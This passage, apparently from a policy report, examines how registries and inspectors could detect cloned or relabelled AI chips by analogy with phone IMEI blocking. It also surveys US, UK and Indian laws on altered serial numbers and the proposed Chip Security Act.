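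- DIRBS marks an IMEI as a clone if it appears on a newer type of network than its model supports. If GSMA's database lists a 3G phone and the IMEI turns up on a 4G network, another device must be using the number, unless the database is wrong.

Seven phones with one SIM card each could share a device number and pass the duplicate test. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more people who just swap SIM cards. Khalid gave a different threshold, more than three phone numbers, in a question-and-answer sheet that GSMA (2023) published for an event held the same week, so it isn't clear which rule DIRBS was using. The clone test misses any copy that uses a device number from an equally modern model. ITU considers a reprogrammed phone very hard to spot if its new device number belongs to the same make and model and nobody else is using it.

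Call records can also reveal duplicate identifiers. ITU's *Addressing mobile devices with a duplicate unique identifier* (2020) includes conflicts of time and distance among its detection methods, since one phone can't make calls from two distant cities ten minutes apart. The same test would work for GPUs. Reports of one identifier from Santiago and Nairobi an hour apart would conflict, but reports a week apart would not, because the server could have been flown from one city to the other.

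Profit's *PTA blocks 100 million mobile devices in fiscal year 2024-25* (2026) reports that Pakistan blocked about 27 million phones with duplicated or cloned IMEIs, along with 72 million counterfeits or replicas and 868,000 lost or stolen phones. Profit attributes all of these to a single year, but they may be a running total, since ITU had already counted about 53 million blocked IMEIs in 2019. Neither source gives the number of genuine phones blocked by mistake, which is needed to judge the system's accuracy.

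A single identifier can also appear on thousands of devices. Android Authority reports that a police officer's phone in India came back from repair with a different IMEI, and that police found the same IMEI on 13,557 other phones made by vivo. They opened a case against the manufacturer.

### The innocent owner of a copied number

If a regulator blocks a copied number, it cuts off the genuine phone as well as the copies. The ITU warns that owners of genuine phones could complain and sue.

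Pakistan first tries to identify the real phone. Under the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's *DIRBS SOP 2017* (2017), the system's operating procedure, everyone using the number gets a text message and has 15 days to prove that their phone is the real one, though a table in the document allows one day. The evidence includes an identity card, the purchase invoice, the warranty card, and photographs of the phone and its box. According to Khalid's answers, the manufacturer also checks the phone's serial number and colour.

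Even if the owner succeeds, the regulator still blacklists the number but makes an exception for the owner's SIM card, so the phone works only with that card. To sell the phone, the owner has to ask the regulator to link it to the buyer's SIM card, which takes two or three days.

The regulator was more lenient with phones already in use when full blocking began. Phones with copied or invalid numbers could keep working with their existing SIM cards for the rest of their lives. A chip registry would face a similar choice about GPUs whose records were muddled before it opened, and an amnesty might persuade more owners to declare them.

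A GPU's device key could resolve a mismatch faster than an invoice. The ITU suggested in 2020 that phones could sign a random number with a key installed at the factory, but noted that nobody had implemented this. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can already do it, so an owner whose chip's serial number was copied could often show within minutes that their chip is genuine.

A second identifier would help with older chips. ITU's *Consumer-centric framework for combating counterfeit and stolen information in practice*, a set of slides from a registry vendor, recommends recording each phone's serial number at import to show later which copy is genuine. It also recommends hiding the list of valid IMEIs from mobile operators, because counterfeiters look for real numbers to copy. A forger can also use a public warranty database to test whether a serial number is real.

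Cheating also changes once a registry exists. In *PTA & FIA Joint Efforts to curb identity Misuse*, the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority describes fraudsters who reprogram fake phones with approved IMEIs and use stolen passport details to register phones. If a chip registry reliably rejects invented identifiers, its operators should expect more duplicated ones.

Phone registries would have a large advantage over a chip registry because most people want their phone to connect to a mobile network and can't avoid the check for long. A GPU can train an AI system in a closed data centre without ever contacting a registry. Exports would also be a problem, as they are for phones. A speaker in a question-and-answer document from ITU (2023) said that nobody could track an exported counterfeit phone until national registries shared their data. Chip smuggling nearly always crosses a border, so separate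 national registries would miss most of the duplicates that matter.

### Innocent causes of a mismatch

| Cause | What an inspector sees | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Typing or scanning error | A number that nobody issued, or one for an unrelated product | A second reading from the hardware |
| Replaced module | One or two unfamiliar modules in the right server | The repair log and the manufacturer's receipt |
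| Reprinted label | The right number on an unusual label | The number stored in the module |
| Late record | A chip with the wrong owner or address | Transfer documents dated before the inspection |
| Shortened number | Two chips that share a number in one database | The full numbers |

Late records alone can cause many mismatches. At CNAS's rough failure rate of 5% a year, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that takes a month to record each replacement will have an unexpected module in about 42 slots at any time. If it updates its records only once a year, it will average about 250 such slots.

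A registry can create false duplicates by shortening identifiers. TIA's *White Paper on Pseudo-ESN Collisions* (2005) describes how American phones moved from 32-bit identifiers to 56-bit ones. Older networks still needed 32 bits, so engineers derived a short number from each long one, and two phones could end up with the same short number. If a registry shortened a million GPU identifiers to 32 bits in this way, it should expect at least 116 pairs to match by chance, which it can avoid by storing the full identifiers.

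Poor matching rules have a similar effect. ServiceNow's *Detecting duplicate CIs* (2026), a manual for software that companies use to track their equipment, warns that a large number of duplicates may come from weak identification rules. The software creates a task for someone to review each set of duplicates, which is also a sensible default for a chip registry.

Smugglers will offer innocent explanations too, so inspectors should ask for the explanation in writing and check it against records that the owner doesn't control. Baker gives an example from nuclear inspections, in which Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that some suspicious material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for filtering acid. If a chip owner says that a module was replaced under warranty, the manufacturer can confirm or deny it.

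### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1% of 10,000 chips are false. A check flags 95% of the false chips, but also 2% of the genuine ones, perhaps because of late records. There are 99 times as many genuine chips, so the check flags 198 of them and only 95 false ones.

| | False chips | Genuine chips | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Alarm at the first check | 95 | 198 | 32% |
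| Alarm at a second, independent check as well | 90 | 4 | 96% |

After one alarm, the chip is still more likely to be genuine than false, so the result justifies a second check but not an accusation. After two alarms, the case is strong, although about four owners of genuine chips would still be under suspicion. Requiring both alarms also misses ten of the 100 false chips, compared with five for a single check.

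The chance that an alarm is right depends heavily on how common false chips are. If 10% of the chips were false, the first alarm would be right 84% of the time, but if only 0.1% were, that would fall below 5%. Inspectors rarely know the true share, so they should be wary of quoting a precise probability for any one chip. They can still compare sites by giving more weight to an alarm at a warehouse with a history of missing servers than to the same alarm at a data centre with clean records.

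False alarms also make a sample harder to interpret. In an honest data centre, 150 checks with a 2% false-alarm rate would produce three alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. That is the same as the chance of finding a replica when 2% of the stock is fake. A rule that failed any site with a single unexplained alarm would therefore fail nearly every honest site, so inspectors have to follow up each alarm before judging the site.

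Better record-keeping may be a cheaper way to make alarms more reliable than better technology. If operators recorded replacements promptly and the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, a single alarm would be correct 83% of the time.

### What makes two checks independent

The increase from 32% to 96% requires the second check to make mistakes for different reasons than the first. A false alarm on a genuine chip at the first check shouldn't make one at the second more likely, and a deception that gets a false chip past one check shouldn't automatically get it past the other.

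Suppose half of the 198 false alarms come from late entries in the reference list. If the second check uses the same list, those 99 genuine chips will fail it too. Only about 47% of the chips that fail both checks will be false, even though each check on its own is as accurate as before.

Reading the UUID in nvidia-smi and then on a monitoring dashboard is close to doing one check twice, because both get it through the same driver. Two inspectors who use the same outdated photographs of a genuine board will make the same mistake. A chip's label and its box aren't independent evidence either if one person could have printed both.

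Opening the case and requesting a signature from the GPU is a much better combination. The inspector would notice an empty case even if a relay had fooled the signature check. The signature check can also catch a convincing replica that might pass a quick look inside, because the replica has no device key. Both checks can still fail together if the inspector looks up the module number and the certificate in the same faulty table.

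The second check should therefore avoid whatever probably caused the first alarm. If a module number doesn't match the list, the inspector can ask the manufacturer for its own shipping record. If a speed test result is strange, the inspector should look for overheating and repeat the test on a cool GPU before opening any hardware.

### Preserving the evidence

An inspector who finds a mismatch may have to convince a court, a treaty partner or the manufacturer months later, by which time the owner may have repaired, sold or scrapped the module. A registry entry that was wrong on the day of the inspection may also be correct a week later, so the inspector should save a dated copy of it along with the hardware reading.

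Before anyone touches the server, the inspector should photograph the label, the seals and the module's position in the rack. Saving each program's original output is better than typing a summary, because someone else can search the output for errors. For attestation, the inspector should keep the random number, the signed report, the certificates and the response to the revocation check. Another expert can then verify the report's signature years later, which isn't possible with a screenshot of a dashboard.

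The inspector can hash every file and give the owner a signed list of the hashes before leaving, so that neither side can later alter a file unnoticed. The files should include the record of how the inspector drew the sample, since an owner may claim that the inspector singled out a few modules known to be faulty.

If the inspector removes a module, each person who takes charge of it should sign for it and note the time and the seal number. Tests that could change the module should come last, preferably with the owner's expert present. Even switching on a server can overwrite old log entries, so the inspector should first copy any logs that can be read while it is off. Opening the chip's package is a last resort, because the owner can't have the test repeated afterwards.

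When the same identifier appears at two sites, inspectors need to coordinate their visits. If a team in Santiago questions the owner of module 0417 before another team reaches the device with the same number in Nairobi, the Nairobi device may disappear. Both teams should read the number, request a signature and secure the hardware on the same day, before either owner learns why they came.

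## How the law treats altered serial numbers on other goods

Proof that somebody changed a chip's identifier helps a prosecutor only if the change, or something done with the chip afterwards, is an offence. For guns, vehicles and mobile phones, legislators have created offences that concern the number itself, so a prosecutor doesn't also have to prove theft or smuggling. No such general rule covers branded goods, but American courts have applied trademark law to sellers of genuine products whose serial numbers or markings had been removed or replaced.

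### Guns

Receiving a gun with a removed or altered serial number has been a federal crime in the United States since 1938. The current law, section 922(k) of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to knowingly transport, ship, receive or possess a firearm whose importer's or manufacturer's serial number has been removed, obliterated or altered. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In a possession case, the prosecutor must also show that the gun crossed a state or national border at some point.

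The list of forbidden acts doesn't include removing the number, but it hardly needs to, since anyone who files off a number possesses the gun when they finish. Because possession is an offence, the prosecutor also doesn't have to find out who removed the number, which may be impossible once the gun has changed hands several times.

The prosecutor must prove that the accused knew about both the gun and its missing or altered serial number. The Ninth Circuit's *14.19 Firearms*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, treats these as separate elements. Someone who looked after a locked case for a friend might not have known about either. The accused doesn't need to know why the number is missing or whether the gun is stolen.

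A regulation published by ATF, the federal agency that licenses gun makers, also requires them to engrave, cast or stamp an individual serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, its main structural part. A maker can't use the same number twice, and the number must not be easy to remove. The server labels in the Supermicro case would not meet the second requirement if, as alleged, they came off with the help of a hair dryer.

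The U.S. Code's *Identification of firearms* also requires anyone who has a machine gun, silencer or other covered weapon without a serial number to mark it with one that the government assigns.

### When a damaged number counts as altered

Most court rulings on the word "altered" concern sentencing, not section 922(k). Federal guidelines, which judges must consult but needn't follow, recommend a longer sentence for many gun crimes if the gun's serial number was altered. The increase applies even if the defendant didn't know about the alteration. For Charles Sands, a convicted felon in Michigan who had a pistol with scratched numbers, it raised the recommended sentence from 46–57 months to 70–87 months.

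The leading case began in 2002, when San Francisco police saw Kennard Carter throw a pistol into a bin. Nobody could read its serial number with the naked eye, but a laboratory could with a microscope. Carter argued that the number was therefore still traceable, and that a scratched-out 3 would count as altered only if somebody had turned it into another digit, such as an 8. In *United States v. Carter* (2005), the Ninth Circuit rejected both arguments. It defined an altered or obliterated number as one "materially changed in a way that makes accurate information less accessible". The judges reasoned that people who trade guns on the street rarely have microscopes, so they can't tell a gun that looks untraceable from one that is. The same reasoning could apply to a GPU with no label whose die identifier an inspector could still read through the test port.

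Appeals courts then disagreed about numbers that were scratched but readable. Three allowed the longer sentence if the damage made the number less legible. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Charles Sands* (2020) required a number that the unaided eye couldn't read. The Second Circuit's *United States v. St. Hilaire* (2020) agreed, partly because police officers and judges can easily apply the test and it doesn't punish accidental damage or half-hearted attempts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 828* settled the disagreement in November 2024 by adding the unaided-eye test to the guideline.

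The test is harder to apply than it sounds. The trial judge in Sands's case first relied on photographs. After Sands won his appeal, the judge examined the pistol itself and found two of its three numbers unreadable. According to Midpage's *United States v. Charles Sands*, a summary of the second appeal, the higher court accepted this finding even though ATF agents had managed to read the numbers.

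Manufacturers often put the same number on several parts of a gun. St. Hilaire's pistol had three copies, one of them clearly legible, and the police had already used the number to check whether the gun was stolen. He still got the increase because the parts are interchangeable, so a gun with one unreadable number is, in the Second Circuit's words, "just a swap or two away from being untraceable". In July 2026 the Third Circuit reached the same result under the new wording in *United States v. Craddock*, which involved a pistol with a legible number on the slide and a partly scratched one on the frame. A server resembles these pistols because its case and each of its modules have separate numbers and technicians can swap the modules.

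Covering a number can count as altering it. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Shabazz*, thick black paint hid the number on a shotgun. The police laboratory removed the paint with acetone and read the number, but the court still treated it as altered. The SANDKYAN labels are closely parallel if, as reported, workers stuck them over NVIDIA's labels.

The damage to a serial number doesn't have to be deliberate. In another 2020 case, the Sixth Circuit overruled a trial judge who had held that damage from negligence or ordinary wear didn't count. The 2024 guideline refers to a number that "was modified", which might give defence lawyers a reason to raise the point again. Punishing people for wear would be a poor rule for computer hardware, because technicians handle it regularly and it runs hot enough to damage labels.

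Rules on altered serial numbers don't cover a gun that never had one. The Ninth Circuit held in 2001 that a homemade silencer without a number couldn't have an altered one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *AIB 819* describes a later amendment that added a separate sentencing increase for certain offences involving "ghost guns", which are unmarked, privately made guns.

None of these changes to the guidelines redefined "altered" in section 922(k). In *United States v. Adams* (2002), the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held that a serial number is "altered" under that section if any change makes it appreciably harder to read. One digit on Adams's pistol could have been a 3 or a 5. Someone in Boston whose gun has a scratched but readable serial number might therefore be guilty under section 922(k) without facing a longer recommended sentence for the scratches.

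### The constitutional challenges

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to keep and bear arms. In *Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court held that if the amendment's text covers what a person was doing, the government must show that a restriction fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation. Later that year a federal judge in West Virginia struck down section 922(k) on this basis. The government appealed, arguing that law-abiding people don't typically own guns with obliterated numbers (United States, 2022). In 2024 the full Fourth Circuit upheld the law in *United States v. Price*.

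The Second Circuit's *United States v. Gomez* (2025) also upheld the ban on possessing guns with obliterated serial numbers. Adam Gomez had pleaded guilty to possessing such a gun, a Glock pistol. The judges rejected his challenge for two main reasons. First, a serial number has no effect on how a gun works, so Gomez could have defended himself just as well with an identical pistol that had one. Second, guns without their numbers aren't in common use for lawful purposes. The judges cited a 1996 study of Boston gun markets, which found that people obliterate numbers only to avoid being connected with a theft, another crime or an illegal purchase on somebody else's behalf.

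In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Gomez's lawyer, Egan (2026), asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that three appeals courts had upheld the law for different reasons. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026) lists the petition as denied on 23 March 2026. The denial left the decisions upholding the law in place, but it wasn't a ruling that the law is constitutional.

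Nobody has a comparable constitutional right to a GPU, so a law on chip identifiers wouldn't face this challenge. But the second reason in *Gomez* would be weaker for chips, because an unusual label on a server is poorer evidence of bad intent than a filed-off serial number on a pistol.

### Vehicles

In 1984 Congress took a different approach to cars, with separate provisions for people who alter an identifying number, people who deal in the altered goods, and the goods themselves.

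Section 511 of title 18 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly remove, obliterate, tamper with or alter the identification number of a motor vehicle or vehicle part. The section covers numbers that identify vehicles and parts under federal safety and theft-prevention law, chiefly the 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN) and the markings on major parts such as engines and doors. It does not cover other numbers, such as a stock number that a dealer paints on a windscreen.

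Section 2321 covers anyone who buys, receives or possesses a vehicle or part in order to sell or otherwise dispose of it, knowing that its number has been altered. The maximum sentence is ten years, twice the maximum for altering the number. This makes sense if the aim is to take the profit out of car theft, because one dealer can provide work for many people who alter numbers. A driver who keeps an altered car for personal use doesn't commit this offence, even if the driver knows the number was altered.

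Section 511 also has exceptions for people with ordinary reasons to disturb a number:

- a repairer may remove or alter it if the repair reasonably requires this;
- a scrap processor or demolisher may do so while complying with state law;
- anyone may restore or replace a number in the way that state law allows.

These exceptions don't protect someone who knows the vehicle or part is stolen. A body shop can therefore cut a marked panel out of a crashed car, but it can't put that car's VIN plate on a stolen one and call it a repair. Dealers are similarly protected because section 2321 doesn't apply if a collision or fire destroyed the number, or if an exception covered the person who altered it.

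Replacement car parts could easily cause false alarms, as replacement modules do in a data centre. For the car models covered, federal marking rules require manufacturers to put the letter R on replacement parts instead of a vehicle's number, so an inspector can tell why a door marked R doesn't match the rest of the car.

Section 512 lets the government seize and keep an altered vehicle or part without convicting anyone. It makes exceptions for alterations caused by collision or fire, for the lawful repairs and scrapping described above, and for vehicles with a valid replacement number. It also protects an owner who fitted a part without knowing its number had been altered. It has no such exception for someone who unknowingly bought a whole altered car, but a general law passed in 2000 lets innocent owners contest most federal civil forfeitures and would probably help that buyer.

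### Phones

A phone's IMEI is electronic, so a person can change it without leaving a physical mark. In the United Kingdom, the Mobile Telephones (Re-programming) Act 2002 makes it an offence to change any electronic identifier unique to a mobile wireless device, or to interfere with its operation, with a maximum sentence of five years. The ban on interference matters because a phone can report a false number while the true one stays in its memory. An equivalent rule for GPUs would cover altered firmware that reports a false number, which a ban on removing or changing the stored number might not.

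Under the Act, only the manufacturer, or someone with its written consent, may change a phone's identifier, so the owner can't authorise a change. The Act has no exception for repair, so a shop that restored a phone's original number after a fault would also need consent. Server technicians routinely write the old serial number to a replacement mainboard, and under a similar rule they would need permission from the manufacturer, such as Dell or Supermicro.

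In 2006 Parliament extended the Act to anyone who offers or agrees to change an identifier. An undercover officer can now get evidence against a shop by asking for the service, without having to prove that the shop reprogrammed a particular phone. The Act also makes it an offence to have equipment that can change an identifier and intend to use it unlawfully, or to supply such equipment while knowing or believing that the customer intends to do so. Intent has to be part of the offence because the same cable and software may have honest uses.

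The Act doesn't specify what a person must know to be guilty of changing an identifier, although English courts usually presume that a serious offence requires some guilty knowledge. The Act doesn't forbid having a reprogrammed phone. Someone who buys one can be convicted of handling stolen goods only if a prosecutor shows that the phone was stolen and that the buyer knew or believed it was.

Under section 42 of India's Telecommunications Act 2023, a person who tampers with a telecommunication identifier can receive up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million rupees, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone who wilfully possesses radio equipment knowing that its identifier is unauthorised or has been tampered with. India's 2024 Telecom Cyber Security Rules also forbid intentionally removing or altering an equipment identification number.

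The Indian rules also create the records that investigators need to enforce them. Manufacturers must register IMEIs with the government before the first sale, and importers must do so before import. Amendments from 2025 require dealers in used phones to check each IMEI against a government database of tampered and blocked numbers, which makes it harder for dealers to claim they didn't know. The amendments also forbid manufacturers to give new phones an IMEI already in use on Indian networks. This addresses cases like the 13,557 vivo phones that shared one IMEI, which could have happened without a thief or repair shop.

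### Branded goods

A trademark shows buyers which company is responsible for a product. Serial numbers usually aren't trademarks. Once a company has sold a genuine product, the buyer can normally resell it under the company's brand without permission. This rule, which American lawyers call the first sale doctrine, lets eBay sellers advertise a used NVIDIA card as an NVIDIA card.

The doctrine doesn't protect a reseller whose product is materially different from the one the company sells, meaning that buyers would care about the difference. Buyers who rely on the brand name would then get something other than what they expect. A missing serial number can be a material difference even if the rest of the product is unchanged.

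In *Beltronics v. Midwest Inventory* (2009), the Tenth Circuit upheld an order against selling genuine radar detectors whose serial number labels had been removed or replaced with false ones. Beltronics, which made the detectors, required its distributors to charge a minimum price. Some of them sold detectors more cheaply to Midwest, which resold them as new on eBay. Somebody had altered the labels to stop Beltronics from tracing these sales. The detectors worked, but Beltronics gave warranties, software upgrades, rebates and recall notices only to customers whose detectors had original serial numbers, so Midwest's customers were getting less than the brand led them to expect.

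The court also said that a reseller could probably avoid liability by telling buyers clearly enough about the difference. This follows the principle in *Champion Spark Plug v. Sanders* (1947), where the Supreme Court allowed a company to sell reconditioned Champion plugs under the Champion name if it plainly marked them as repaired or used. A firm that refurbishes GPUs could do the same.

A missing number can also matter because it undermines quality control. In *Davidoff v. CVS* (2009), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a pharmacy chain for selling Davidoff perfume with the production codes removed. Davidoff used the codes to detect counterfeits and recall faulty batches. It didn't have to prove that any particular bottle was fake or defective, because removing the codes had taken away its means of finding out.

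*Intel v. Terabyte*, a 1993 Ninth Circuit case, is the closest to AI hardware. Terabyte sold Intel maths coprocessors, chips that sped up arithmetic in personal computers. Somebody had replaced Intel's markings with those of faster, more expensive models. Intel had made the chips, which carried its name, but had never offered them as the faster models. The court upheld the finding of trademark infringement because buyers were likely to be confused. A buyer whose remarked chip overheated or gave wrong answers would probably have blamed Intel.

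A seller can infringe a trademark unknowingly, although knowledge affects the consequences. The Supreme Court held in *Romag v. Fossil* (2020) that a court may award the seller's profits to the trademark owner without proof of wilful infringement, but that the seller's state of mind is an important consideration. The separate crime of trafficking in counterfeit goods requires intent and knowledge.

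Trademark law is much less useful if the buyer is part of the scheme. A company that knowingly orders smuggled GPUs under a false label isn't confused about what it is buying. The trademark owner also has to decide to sue, and its commercial interests may not match the government's. The Supreme Court ruled in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) that the main American infringement provisions apply only to uses of a mark in domestic commerce, so they usually wouldn't cover a relabelled server that a Malaysian firm sells to a Chinese one.

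### The five regimes compared

| | Guns, US | Vehicles, US | Phones, UK | Phones, India | Branded goods, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected number | Importer's or manufacturer's serial number | Federally required number on a vehicle or part | Electronic identifier unique to a device | IMEI and other telecom identifiers | None as such, only what the brand tells buyers |
| Forbidden acts | Transport, shipping, receipt, possession | Alteration; dealing in altered goods | Changing or interfering, or offering to; some dealings in tools | Tampering; possession | Sales likely to confuse buyers |
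| What the accused must know | That the number is missing or altered | That they are altering a number or, for dealers, that somebody has | Not stated for changes; intent, knowledge or belief for tools | That they are altering a number or, for possessors, that somebody has | Nothing, for civil liability |
| Who may change the number | No exception in section 922(k) | Repairers, scrap firms, anyone following state rules on replacement | Manufacturer, or anyone with its written consent | Manufacturer, under the 2017 rules that the present ones replaced | Brand owner; resellers who make the difference clear |
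| What happens to the object | Forfeiture | Forfeiture, with exceptions | No special rule | Networks can block it | A court can stop its sale and order false labels destroyed |

The regimes can treat the same act quite differently. Covering a gun's printed serial number with a sticker may make its possessor guilty, as in the case of the painted shotgun. On a car, it would probably count as tampering if the person meant to hide the VIN. On a phone, it would have no effect, because the network reads the number electronically. On a branded product, the result would depend on whether buyers lost something they expected, such as a warranty.

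Possession is the easiest of these offences to prove, but punishing it is fair only if possessors can tell that something is wrong. A gun owner can see file marks, but an altered electronic number looks normal, so the owner has to check it against another record, such as the number on the box or an official database. Without a reference list that buyers can consult, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the possessor of a reprogrammed device knew about the change, and a law that didn't require knowledge would punish people who had no way to check.

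The vehicle rules are the best suited to goods that people repair often and resell for years. They let a mechanic work without the manufacturer's permission, whereas the British phone rule gives manufacturers a veto that they could use against independent repair shops. But the vehicle rules also give a dishonest repairer an easy excuse for an altered number. States can limit this by requiring paperwork for each replacement number, so that an investigator can check the paperwork against the vehicle.

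Forfeiture works even when nobody can prove who altered the number. It also gives buyers a financial reason to check the number before they pay, since they could lose the goods even if nobody goes to prison. Blocking a phone is less severe, because the owner keeps it and can contest the block later, but it works only because the phone has to use a network.

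## What the law says about altered AI chip identifiers

No US federal law appears to make altering a GPU's serial number a crime in itself. Prosecutors instead use export and customs laws, which punish false statements and illegal shipments, and a changed label is mostly useful as evidence of intent. The Chip Security Act, which was close to passing in December 2026, would require checks on where exported chips are, but the version its House sponsors published in June doesn't make altering a serial number a crime either.

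### The laws that already apply

| Law | What a prosecutor must prove | Longest prison term | Is a changed serial number enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False export filings (13 U.S.C. 305) | Knowingly filing false information, or knowingly not filing | 5 years | No, the filing has no field for a server's number |
| Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR 764.2) | A wilful false statement, concealment or evasion | 20 years | Yes, if the purpose is to evade the controls |
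| Smuggling (18 U.S.C. 554) | Exporting goods, or helping to move or hide them beforehand, knowing that the export is illegal | 10 years | No, but it can be part of hiding the goods |
| Marks of origin (19 U.S.C. 1304) | Removing, covering or altering an import's country-of-origin mark to hide what it says | 1 year | Only if the origin mark goes too |

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, are the broadest of the four. Section 764.2 forbids false statements and the concealment of important facts in connection with an export, and separately forbids any action intended to evade the controls. Putting a SANDKYAN label on an H100 to export it without a licence would probably break both rules, even if agents stopped the pallet at the warehouse. Removing NVIDIA's label without replacing it, as Yuan's employee allegedly did, is less clearly a false statement but could still be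 concealment or evasion. The same section forbids altering an export licence but has no equivalent rule against altering the numbers on the goods.

These export regulations also apply most widely abroad. Gigabyte shipped the Shanghai rack from Taiwan, and the rack may never have been in the United States. If it wasn't, the laws on smuggling and export filings wouldn't apply, but the export regulations still could. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made AI chip that is subject to these regulations remains so after another company builds it into a foreign-made server.

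Of the four laws, only the one on marks of origin forbids tampering with a mark on the goods, and it protects only the name of the country where an import was made. Peeling off a label that carries both "Made in Taiwan" and a serial number might break this law if done to hide the origin, but cutting out only the serial number would not.

The announced charges in the two American prosecutions follow the same pattern. In Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, the second of which probably refers to false export filings. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export regulations. They charged Gong, who allegedly directed the relabelling, with conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country. The Supermicro indictment alleges conspiracies to violate the Export Control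 Reform Act, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the United States. Conspiracy to defraud the United States covers deceiving a government agency in its work, so it fits the allegation that a Commerce Department inspector was shown replicas with real serial numbers.

None of these charges is for altering a number, but the labels may still be some of the prosecutors' best evidence. An exporter can blame a clerk for a wrong description on a form. It's much harder to explain why workers put the name of an apparently fake company on NVIDIA's hardware, or why a broker used a hair dryer on a serial-number sticker.

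A separate offence would help most against people who handle the labels but not the paperwork. If a warehouse worker put false labels on GPUs and nobody could prove he knew they were leaving the country, he would probably be acquitted under existing laws. Under a rule like the one for vehicles, the prosecutor would only have to prove that he knowingly altered the numbers.

The better argument for the offence is that a worker facing his own charge has a reason to tell investigators who gave him the labels. One objection is that it would punish the least important person in the scheme, while the organisers already face up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for altering a vehicle's number.

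### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In June one of its sponsors, Huizenga, proposed adding a fuller text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). By November the Senate's defence bill also included the Act, though the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

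On 4 December the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said it had undergone "minimal changes". Congress had not yet released the final wording or voted on it, so the details below come from the June text and could differ from what becomes law.

Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent to, or moved within, a foreign country. The mechanism has to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, such as China. Huizenga lists three kinds and lets Commerce accept others:

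- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements from a company that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server.

The company making the statement must be American, the subsidiary of an American company, or one that Commerce considers reliable. The text calls these statements "attestations", but they don't involve a signature from the chip. An American company or its subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous control over the chips, including their repair and disposal.

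Some of the mechanisms would expose a false identifier better than others. Auditors could carry out "inventories" just by reading the labels on server cases, and the replicas in the Supermicro case were allegedly built to pass that check. The requirement of reliable verification would let Commerce demand more, such as opening a random sample of servers, but the June text does not oblige it to. A location check would be harder to fool with a false label, provided that the chip signs its reply.

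The June text also doesn't direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, which would leave a gap for relabelled exports. Hsu told Lenovo that his baseboards were for an American user, then exported them under a false description. If NVIDIA built location checks into every GPU's firmware, the checks might still work on such boards after export, but an exporter who declares GPUs as "adapters" won't arrange an audit.

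### Tampering reports and a possible registry

Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden destination. Reportable cases would include evidence that someone had tampered with a chip or tried to disable, spoof or falsify the mechanism. Moving a serial-number sticker onto a replica before an audit would probably count, because it is meant to mislead the auditor, but changing the sticker might not count if no audit or other check relied on it.

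Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which summarises a committee press release, says the March version would require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. Because the June text uses the word "may", Commerce could decide not to require reports at all. The department would also have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair a failed mechanism, which seems sensible because many alarms have innocent causes.

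A less prominent clause in Huizenga's bill could do more for identifiers. It would let Commerce keep a registry of exported AI chips, including the location and current end user of "each such product", and require companies that design, make, sell, distribute or guard the chips to supply the necessary information. The text doesn't mention serial numbers, but it's hard to see how Commerce could record the location of each of 10,000 identical GPUs without them. Commerce wouldn't have to keep the registry, and Congress would still have to give BIS enough staff to do it.

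The deadlines are short. If the president signed the Act on 20 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

| Time after signing | What Commerce must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to propose | 18 July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations | 16 September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exports | 20 December 2027 |
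| 2 years | Finish the first study of stronger mechanisms | 20 December 2028 |

Commerce would have only 95 days between the draft and the final rule. The first mechanisms would have to use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which probably rules out physical fingerprints. The Act wouldn't direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need new hardware. If the study finds that stronger mechanisms are appropriate, Commerce could take up to two more years to require them.

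The study must estimate what it would cost to defeat each mechanism on a large scale, which would fill the gap in public estimates for extracting device keys. The estimates may go in a classified annex, which would help officials set the rules without revealing the costs to smugglers.

### The argument over feasibility

Supporters of the Act argue that paperwork hasn't kept restricted chips out of China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, pointed to a committee report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted NVIDIA chips, and to the charges in March 2026 over servers worth billions of dollars. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants exported chips "tagged" so that officials can tell which country they go to. The supporters' strongest argument is that BIS has very few officers abroad, who could use an automatic check on every chip to decide which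 data centres to visit first.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly infeasible, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Representative Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA had privately assured him that it could comply. His account contradicts the association's position, but NVIDIA hasn't confirmed it. Foster said he hadn't asked why the company didn't introduce tracking voluntarily.

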